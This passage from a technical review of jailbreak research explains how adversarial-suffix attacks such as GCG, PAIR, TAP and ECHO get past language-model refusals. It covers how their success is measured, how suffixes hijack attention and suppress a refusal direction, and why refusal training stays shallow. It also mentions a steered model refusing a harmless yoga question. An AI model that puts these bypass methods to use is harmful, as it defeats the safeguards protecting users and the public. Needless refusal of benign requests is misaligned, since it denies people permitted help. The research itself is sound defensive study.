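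The apostrophes alone had made Llama-3.1-8B look much less safe than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, which scored 16.8% by the phrase test and 17.2% by content. Someone comparing the two models might easily have attributed the difference to a change in Meta's safety training.

The phrase test can also undercount successes, because a reply can open with an apology or a warning and still provide what the user asked for. For plain harmful requests to Mistral-7B, the test gave a success rate of 16%, against 46% for the content judge. But the content judge was lenient and counted replies with heavy caveats or missing details as successes. Across all seven models, it rated only 2.6% of replies as giving fully usable harmful content.

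A list of fixed phrases is particularly unreliable for detecting refusals under suffix attacks, because a suffix can change the style of a reply without changing its substance. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat responded to a GCG string with a refusal that included the words "I must inform thee that I cannot provide thee". A program searching for "I cannot" would detect the refusal, but one searching for "I can't help you" would count the attack as a success.

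### Scoring the content with StrongREJECT

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to measure how much useful information a reply contains. They first examined the requests, since a bad request makes any score hard to interpret. In AdvBench, 24 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions. Such near-duplicates weaken a test on held-out requests, because a suffix may already have worked on almost the same request during the search. Other datasets contain questions that no model could answer, such as whether a user has cancer "based on these symptoms" when the prompt lists no symptoms.

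StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories. Souly and colleagues checked that major models refused them and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. They wrote 70% of the requests themselves and took the rest from other sources, after checking for duplicates.

A language model then reads each request and reply and answers three questions. Did the model refuse? How convincing was the reply, from 1 to 5? How specific was it, from 1 to 5? Subtracting 1 from each rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ are the rescaled ratings for convincing and specific, the score is

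$$(1 - r) \times \frac{c + s}{2}$$

The empty reply about cheese might get 2 for being convincing and 1 for being specific. These rescale to 0.25 and 0, which average to a score of 0.125. A full description of how Camembert is made might get 5 for both and a final score of 1. A refusal scores 0 however well written it is.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the StrongREJECT rubric, under which the judging model must choose the higher rating when in doubt. The judging model must also identify the reply's errors and flaws, but it has no correct answer to compare the reply against. If it doesn't detect that a claim is false, a confident and detailed fabrication can get a high score. StrongREJECT is therefore much better at detecting empty replies than wrong ones.

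To test the scores, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate replies to 60 of the requests, using 17 jailbreaks and four models. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so they added Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals, to get more harmful replies. The result was 1,361 replies, each with a median human rating between 0 and 1:

| Method | Average overestimate | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
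|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The last column compares how each method and the human raters ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The negative value for refusal phrases is perhaps the most damaging result in the table, because a researcher using that test would tend to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher, as well as getting inflated numbers.

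The overestimate of 0.484 is specific to this mixture of models and attacks, so subtracting it from older success rates would not correct them. The HarmBench classifier does nearly as well as StrongREJECT here, which gives some reason to trust the recent rates from Xiao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that StrongREJECT agreed well with human judgements on two datasets, and that the choice of evaluator can change a study's conclusions.

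Souly and colleagues then used their rubric to score 37 jailbreaks on all 313 requests. On GPT-4o, only two jailbreaks averaged above 0.5. But when they took the best jailbreak for each request, the average rose to 0.95. Most individual attacks were much weaker than their inventors had claimed, but a person willing to try all of them could still get a good answer to almost every request.

### Are jailbroken answers as good as ordinary ones?

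A poor answer can mean that the model is still partly refusing, that it lacks the knowledge, or that the jailbreak has impaired its ability to answer. To separate impairment from refusal, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments. They gave jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model that doesn't refuse, and they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

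The first experiment still relied on a language model's judgement of harmful replies. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by making models refuse questions with known answers, mainly school maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP. They did so in three ways:

- They added an instruction to refuse all questions on the subject.
- They fine-tuned the model to refuse such questions.
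- They reworded maths problems to sound dangerous, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. "1 + 1" became a question about counting bombs.

The third method might make a problem harder as well as more alarming. To check for this, the researchers also wrote versions with the same numbers and logic, replacing the dangerous subjects with unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model could solve the unicorn version.

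They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak, including GCG, and recorded two things: how often the model gave an answer at all, and how often that answer was correct. If $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $J$ is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers, the jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{B - J}{B}$$

The tax is zero if the jailbroken answers are as accurate as the original ones, and 100% if they are all wrong. $J$ excludes refusals, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax.

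The original Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, reduced that accuracy by up to 91% in relative terms, leaving only about 8% of the answers correct. The largest relative drop in any of the experiments was 92%.

Llama could still do the maths. Adding an instruction that countered the order to refuse returned its accuracy to normal. Fine-tuning the refusals away preserved most of its accuracy, as did a prompt containing many examples of answered questions. The loss therefore came from particular jailbreaks, not from the refusal training.

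The effect was smaller but still present in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model with its own safety training. It refused 92.8% of the maths problems reworded to sound dangerous. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got answers to over 99% of them, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, the correct difference between two workers' earnings was 20 kilograms of goods. A jailbroken model explained its working in detail but misapplied the pay rises halfway through and answered 7.

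The tax was not consistently lower for larger models or higher for harder maths problems. There was also no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much accuracy the model lost. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the more effective of their 37 jailbreaks did more damage. The two results are compatible if effective attacks often disrupt the model but don't have to. The low-tax attacks in the second study show that a jailbreak can get past a refusal without reducing accuracy.

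GCG seems to have been one of the attacks that reduced accuracy less, at least on school maths. Nikolić and colleagues report that it succeeded about as often as TAP but had a very different effect on accuracy, and they name TAP among the attacks with large losses. This would make sense, since TAP rewrites the prompt around the question, while GCG leaves the user's words intact and adds tokens after them. A string of gibberish could still distract a model from a calculation, so its effect would have to be measured for each model and task.

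The multiple-choice results also need to be adjusted for guessing. The original Llama 3.1 70B answered 79.2% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and random guessing would get about 25%. A jailbreak that left the model guessing at random would therefore have a tax of only 68%. On open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the same disruption could bring the tax close to 100%.

### Replacing the affirmative target

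A search for suffixes that make an opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely may choose ones that don't produce a real answer if the opening is a poor guide to the rest of the reply. Two prompts can make the opening equally likely, and so have the same loss, even though one leads to a detailed answer and the other to a vague warning.

Several newer methods change the objective but still focus on signs of compliance. Wu and colleagues describe AdvPrefix, which chooses different target openings for different models, and DSN, which also lowers the probability of refusal words. In their tests, DSN succeeded more often than GCG on Llama-3.1-8B (40% against 30%) and Qwen2.5-7B (65% against 46%). GJO removes some of the constraints on the form of the reply. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it succeeded 64% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 44% for GCG.

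Wu and colleagues propose ECHO, a method that makes small changes to the wording of a request, generates the whole reply to each version, and scores how harmful the reply is. It keeps the versions whose replies score highest and repeats. The scoring model is small enough to run at every step. Wu and colleagues trained it on replies to earlier jailbreaks, using the average rating of three larger models as the correct score.

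To find out how much the scoring mattered, they ran the same search on Llama-2-7B-Chat with four different scores. Each run used the same 100 requests:

| What guided the search | Average StrongREJECT score | HarmBench success |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.062 | 1% |
| Words from the request that recur in the reply | 0.099 | 2% |
| Probability of "Sure, here is" | 0.253 | 8% |
| Harmfulness of the whole reply | 0.793 | 59% |

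The comparison favours whole-reply scoring, but it is not entirely fair to GCG. The target in the third row was the generic "Sure, here is", whereas GCG's target also restates the request. The search also changed words in the request and did not use gradients. The result shows that a generic opening is a poor target for this kind of search, but it may overstate the advantage of whole-reply scoring over GCG's longer target.

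When one language model supplies the score that an attack optimises and another measures its success, the search may find replies that both wrongly rate highly. Wu and colleagues had two people rate 200 of the replies without seeing the automatic scores. The two raters judged 70.5% and 72.5% of the attacks successful, compared with 71% for the HarmBench classifier. At least for these replies, the high scores were not just due to errors by the automatic judges.

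Scoring whole replies isn't necessarily slower overall. Generating a reply takes much longer than computing GCG's loss, but ECHO generated an average of only 877 replies per request. It took 82 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware, compared with 126 seconds for GCG.

A harmfulness score would be the wrong objective for testing retained knowledge, because a false answer can look just as harmful as a true one. Scoring replies against the correct answer would create the same problem for premise 4 as using a target that contains the answer.

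### What a "yes" alone proves

An affirmative opening shows only that the suffix made those words likely, not that the model has the information that should follow. GCG could make Vicuna output most of the arbitrary strings that Zou and colleagues chose, so it can probably make a model begin "Sure, here is the name of the hero's godfather:" whether or not the model was trained on the novel.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a search produces the affirmative opening 95% of the time both in a model that retains the fact and in a control model that never saw it. We then can't use the opening to tell which model we have. Now suppose the first model goes on to give the correct name 60% of the time, and the control model 5% of the time. The correct name is 12 times as likely if the model retains the fact, so it is substantial evidence of retention.

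A wrong name is harder to interpret. With these numbers, the model that retains the fact gives a wrong name or no name 40% of the time, and the control model does so 95% of the time, so this result is evidence against retained knowledge. But if the suffix disrupts the model that retains the fact so badly that it gives the correct name only 10% of the time, the rates become 90% and 95%, and a wrong name is almost no evidence either way. A researcher can estimate this disruption by adding the same suffix to questions whose answers the model is known to have.

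## What changes inside the model when a suffix works?

Researchers have studied the activations of open models to learn how a line of gibberish turns a refusal into an answer. They compare attacks that succeed with attacks that fail to find correlations between the activations and the outcome. They also intervene by altering the activations and checking whether the reply changes, which can show that a particular part of the computation affects the outcome.

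### The residual stream, attention and directions

A model holds one vector for each token in the text and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. Each starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds two things to it: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network (MLP) that works on that position alone. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

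$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Attention is the only step in the model that moves information between token positions. Each of its many heads gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the vector at the last position of the prompt. In a chat model, that position belongs to the template, the fixed markers that follow the user's message, so a suffix can affect the first word only through attention.

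Some properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. To find one, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts and subtract one average vector from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{t \in D_1} x(t) - \frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{t \in D_2} x(t)$$

Suppose a model refuses questions about cheese and answers questions about bread, and suppose its vectors have only two numbers. The cheese questions average (4, 3) and the bread questions average (1, −1). The difference $r$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). A new question with the vector (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along this direction. Subtracting that component leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat{r}$. Real vectors have thousands of entries, so removing a single direction leaves almost everything else in place.

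### Adding and removing the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed this difference for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to get a candidate direction for each layer and template position, then kept the one that worked best on separate prompts.

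They then carried out two interventions. In the first, they removed the direction from every vector at every layer:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but they refused far fewer with the direction $r$ removed. In a second experiment, adding $r$ at one layer while the models processed harmless requests made them refuse those requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

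Removing the direction did little damage to the models' knowledge. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, down from 79.9%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell slightly but consistently.

The first intervention was much weaker on some models when they had a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests when Arditi and colleagues left out Meta's system prompt, but only 22.6% when they included it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

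### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested how a suffix affects this direction. They took a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran 128 harmful requests three ways: alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the last position and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high for the requests alone and with random strings, but with the suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless requests.

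In the same study, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. With the suffix in place, they attended mostly to the suffix and contributed far less to the refusal direction.

The comparison with random strings makes it unlikely that just any extra text would have had this effect. But the experiment shows only a correlation between the weakened direction and the model's compliance, because it didn't restore the direction while keeping the suffix. It also covers only one suffix on one small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge.

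Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the link on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on four models, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried the suffixes on requests they had not been optimised for. For each pair of request and suffix, they measured the suffix's push, which is how far it reduced the component along the refusal direction. In the cheese example, a suffix that lowers the component from 7 to 2 has a push of 5.

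This push was the best predictor of success in three of the four models. With the other measurements held at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 2.9 in Llama 3.2 and 37 in Llama 2. In Vicuna, the best predictor was how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction. Movement at right angles to that direction was a weaker predictor, and was associated with more success in two models and less in the other two.

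These are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also intervened on the search by rewarding GCG for finding suffixes with a larger push on Llama 3.2. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell to about 1% when they rewarded the push more heavily. The gain is real but small, and giving the push too much weight seems to leave out whatever else a suffix needs to do.

### Attention capture

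If a suffix works by drawing attention away from the request, blocking attention to the suffix should bring the refusal back. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this on 1,000 successful GCG attacks on Gemma 2 2B. When they blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix at every layer, nearly all the attacks failed. The attacks rarely failed when they instead blocked attention from the opening words of the reply to the suffix.

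To check whether the blocked attacks failed only because the model no longer opened with "Sure", Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the affirmative opening themselves and blocked the same attention again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. The suffix therefore does more than produce the affirmative opening, which is all that GCG optimises for.

They also tried the reverse on 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks, each pair on the same request, by copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This was enough to make most of the failed attacks succeed. Both interventions place the main effect of a suffix in the few positions just before the reply. This fits with evidence that refusal training acts mostly on the reply's first few tokens.

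To measure how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score. Let $Y$ be the total attention output at the last template position in some layer, and $Y_S$ the part that comes from the suffix. Then

$$D_S = \frac{\langle Y_S, Y \rangle}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the total output is (3, 4), of which the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (0, 1). The suffix's score is (9 + 12)/25, or 0.84, and the request's score is 4/25, or 0.16. The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1.

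GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other added text, including irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In one successful attack, the request's influence began to fade at about the seventh layer, and from about the fifteenth layer on, the suffix accounted for nearly all the output.

Each of these suffixes came from a search on a single request, but most succeeded on over 2% of 741 requests, and the best succeeded on 20% to 60%. In a sample of 350 suffixes, those with higher dominance tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The correlation remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only in attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't simply a by-product of success. However, dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so other properties of a suffix must matter too.

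An intervention by Ben-Tov and colleagues supports the causal reading. They found the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template and scaled them down to a tenth, which doesn't require knowing which tokens belong to a suffix. On a set of attacks that succeeded 60% of the time, this reduced success to 9% for Gemma 2 2B, 16% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU scores fell by at most one percentage point.

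*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) provides some evidence about how much the effect depends on the later layers. Najmuldeen and Mousavi added output modules partway through two Llama models, so the models could generate text without running every layer, and searched for suffixes against each exit. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded on 28% of HarmBench requests with all 32 layers but only 4% when the model stopped at layer 15. On Llama-2-7B, the figures were 44% and 36%. The early exit on Llama-3-8B was much less capable (31% on MMLU, against 62%), so the comparison can't isolate the role of depth.

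A model can answer a request even though the request has almost no influence on the last position of the prompt. Attention runs only backwards, so a suffix can't alter the vectors at the request's tokens, which come before it. The suffix needs to dominate at the point where the reply begins, but each token the model then generates can still draw on those vectors directly for the subject of the request.

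### Evidence against a single direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of subtracting averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they found whole cones of them, with up to five dimensions. If $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are directions at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

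$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

apart from zero. Removing directions sampled from a cone made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding them made the models refuse harmless ones.

Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because changing one direction in one layer can affect another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions where removing one left the others almost unchanged at every layer, and found several that controlled refusal. On Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of these together worked better than removing the original difference-of-averages direction.

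They then ran GCG with the added objective of weakening one of these independent directions. The resulting suffixes did weaken it and succeeded on 36% of requests, so a suffix can affect parts of the refusal mechanism that the original direction doesn't capture. All of these experiments are interventions, but the last one doesn't show how much of the suffixes' success came from weakening that direction.

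Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including questions that lack necessary information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Similarity alone doesn't show how the directions affect behavior, so Joad and colleagues also tested adding each one. All 11 increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the refusal sounded.

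Removing directions had more specific effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in several other categories. A suffix that weakens only the safety direction might therefore not change an unlearned model's reply that it has no information about the hero's godfather, because that reply resembles a refusal for missing knowledge more than a refusal on safety grounds.

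Researchers repeated parts of this work on newer models in 2026. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* computed the difference of averages for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checked the resulting direction by adding and removing it. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* repeated the search for cones on Qwen3 models, but with reasoning mode switched off.

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, and this text can affect whether it refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which refused all 100 of their harmful requests when asked plainly. They steered the model by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction, and varied the chain of thought separately:

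| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Generated again under steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

These interventions show that the original reasoning partly counteracts the steering, and that reasoning from a steered run can produce compliance without further steering. Yang and colleagues tested only this model and didn't use suffixes. If suffixes behave similarly, weakening the refusal direction at the end of the prompt might not be enough to make a reasoning model comply, because the chain of thought could restore the refusal.

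### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

The "refusal direction" is named for how adding or removing it changes whether a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent danger or harm instead. If it does, a suffix might work by keeping the model from representing a harmful request as harmful.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and concentrated on harmful requests the models answered and harmless ones they refused. The vectors for these requests grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, and mainly by whether the model refused at the end of the template, although this grouping is a correlation.

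To get a harmfulness score, Zhao and colleagues compared the vector $h^{(l)}$ at the end of the instruction with the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests at each of $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

A positive score means the request lies closer to the harmful average. A refusal score was calculated the same way, but at the end of the template and from the averages for refused and accepted requests.

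The difference of averages at the end of the instruction also gives a harmfulness direction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction could make models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone weren't enough to distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is strong evidence that the two directions have different effects.

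Zhao and colleagues next measured the refusal and harmfulness scores for prompts that had jailbroken the models. GCG suffixes generally made the refusal score negative, while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. They claim only that this happens in some cases, but results from their classifier suggest that it is common. The classifier labels a prompt harmful when the harmfulness score is positive, and it caught 100% of the successful suffix attacks on Llama 2 and Qwen2 and 91% on Llama 3. It caught only 42% to 75% of the successful attacks that reworded the request persuasively, so some of those made the request look harmless. These results are correlations, and the steering tests used requests without suffixes.

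Three papers from 2026 report findings consistent with this, though all are correlations. *HARC* reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in some layers across five model families. *From Stories to Features* finds that, at the last position before the reply, GCG suffixes strengthen features related to generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. *Beyond the Prompt* finds a similar signal in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes. Before the reply had formed, a classifier gave a median score of 0.998 to harmful requests the model went on to answer and 0.008 to harmless ones it refused.

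In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), researchers started the model's replies with an affirmative opening instead of using a suffix. On Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut refusals from 100% to 15%, while a probe on the activations still separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly. But the probe flagged 97% of requests worded like those in AdvBench and only 49% of harmful requests worded differently. Training the probe on more varied examples made it flag 64% of safe prompts that sounded harmful, up from 12%. Part of what researchers read as a harm signal may therefore be a response to a benchmark's style.

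### Retained judgement and retained facts

Zhao and colleagues describe a high harmfulness score as the model's internal belief that a request is harmful. A more cautious reading is that the model retains a judgement in the sense that its activations still separate harmful from harmless requests while it complies. Fine-tuning further supports this reading, because models trained on up to 400 examples of compliance accepted harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed.

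A model's ability to recognize a forbidden request isn't evidence that it retains the facts needed to answer it. The user's words can be enough to classify the request. For example, a model could recognize that a question about the hero's godfather concerns a forbidden novel without having the godfather's name anywhere in its weights. To give the name, it needs information that the question doesn't contain.

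When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from refusal-trained models, the models' MMLU scores barely changed. This suggests that refusal and knowledge are largely separate in these models, so a suffix can suppress the refusal and leave the knowledge available.

We can't assume the same of unlearned models. If a model has learned to refuse questions about the novel, weakening that refusal could lead it to give the name, provided the name is still in the weights. Against RMU, a suffix would have to counteract the noise in the activations, and the refusal direction might play no part in that. Researchers can look for the directions that unlearning introduces and remove them, which is a separate test from adding a suffix.

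## Do suffix attacks show that refusal is shallow?

A suffix search targets only the opening words of a reply, but the rest of a harmful answer often follows. One explanation is that refusal training mainly changed how replies begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue for this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and say it accounts for suffix attacks and other weaknesses.

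As an extreme case, suppose refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the remaining tokens, given the first, at 100%. The whole answer then has a probability of 0 × 1, or zero, so the model refuses whenever someone simply asks. But if the first token appears by any means, the rest is certain to follow.

### Comparing chat models with base models

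Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B exist both as base models, which have had only pretraining, and as chat models, which their developers also trained to refuse. Qi and colleagues compared the two versions token by token. They took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 to write a harmful answer to each. They then measured how much the chat and base models disagreed about each successive token of those answers. At position $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, the disagreement is the KL divergence

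$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply can open only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives each word a 50% probability, while the chat model gives "Sure" 1% and "Sorry" 99%. The divergence between the two models is 0.64. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the base model gives the likeliest next word 80% and the chat model gives it 78%, and both give the rest to one other word. The divergence is now about 0.001. The real models also diverged much more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

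Refusals also tend to open in the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of the requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues measured the effect of these words by placing refusal openings at the start of the base models' replies. The base Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests with no opening supplied, 14.4% after "I apologize", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening reduced the base Gemma's rate of harmful replies from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model learns from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so refusal training can get most of its effect just by making the opening likely.

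The reverse test starts the chat model's reply with the first words of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time after five such tokens, 51.5% after 10 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the effect therefore comes from the first few tokens. But even after 40 tokens, the model didn't give harmful content in the other 43% of cases, so the opening doesn't fully determine whether the model goes on to give harmful content.

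Fine-tuning gave similar evidence. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the training with a strong penalty on changing the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. After full training, 4.6% of replies were harmful, compared with 88.9% without these penalties.

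### Training a model to recover

If shallowness is the cause, deeper refusal training should make suffixes less effective. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training minimises

$$-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$$

so the model learns to produce the refusal even after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is odd, since it breaks off mid-sentence to refuse. Qi and colleagues mixed in harmless requests to preserve the model's usefulness, and its win rate in a comparison with an older model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

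| Attack | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Recovery training worked much better against supplied openings than against suffixes. If a suffix only produced an affirmative opening, we might expect similar protection against both. GCG can adapt its string to the retrained model, which would explain some of the gap. But the gap also fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that many attacks fail when the affirmative opening is in place but the model can't attend to the suffix.

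These figures compare the retrained model with the original, not with a model that had the same amount of ordinary refusal training. Some of the improvement against GCG could therefore come from the extra refusal training rather than the depth of the refusals.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training examples make refusal shallow. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model gets scores for replies it generates itself. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, harmful openings are too rare for the training to correct what comes after them.

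Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical version of this argument. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a reply after its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the training signal at position $t$ depends on how much $h_t$ varies with the choice of token there. If every choice leads to the same expected harm, training to reduce harm has no reason to favour one over another, and the signal is zero. The amount that position $t$ contributes to the overall variation in harm is

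$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\right]$$

Suppose a model opens with "Sure" or "Sorry" equally often, gives a harmful answer 70% of the time after "Sure", and never gives one after "Sorry". Expected harm is 0.35 before the first token and either 0.7 or 0 after it, so the first token contributes 0.35², or 0.1225, to the variance in harm. The later tokens contribute 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.105. At the start of training, the later tokens therefore matter almost as much as the first.

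If training then lowers the chance of "Sure" to 1%, the later tokens' contribution falls to 0.0021, a fiftieth of what it was. The first token's contribution also falls, to about 0.005, but by then the model rarely opens with "Sure". The model still gives a harmful answer 70% of the time after "Sure", and the later tokens now provide little training signal to change that.

Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep refusal, however well it is done. The strict version of this result holds only if the opening of a reply determines whether the reply is harmful, and the prefilling results suggest that the opening only partly determines this. Those results better fit a weaker version, in which positions with little effect on harm get little training signal.

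Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different explanation, which covers DPO and training on example refusals. After "I cannot fulfil", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well, so there is little left to learn. With the usual loss of $-\log p$ for each token, the gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude $1 - p$, which is 0.95 when the model gives the token a 5% probability and 0.01 when it gives 99%.

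Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 50%, where the push is still 0.5. They present these measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow refusal, but the theorem doesn't establish how much it contributes in real models.

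*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points to another imbalance, in which early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they affect the prediction of every later token. None of these mechanisms is specific to refusal. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that preference training on only the early part of each reply worked as well as, or better than, training on whole replies. In *ConfPO* (2025), training only on tokens the model was unsure about also gave better results than training on all tokens.

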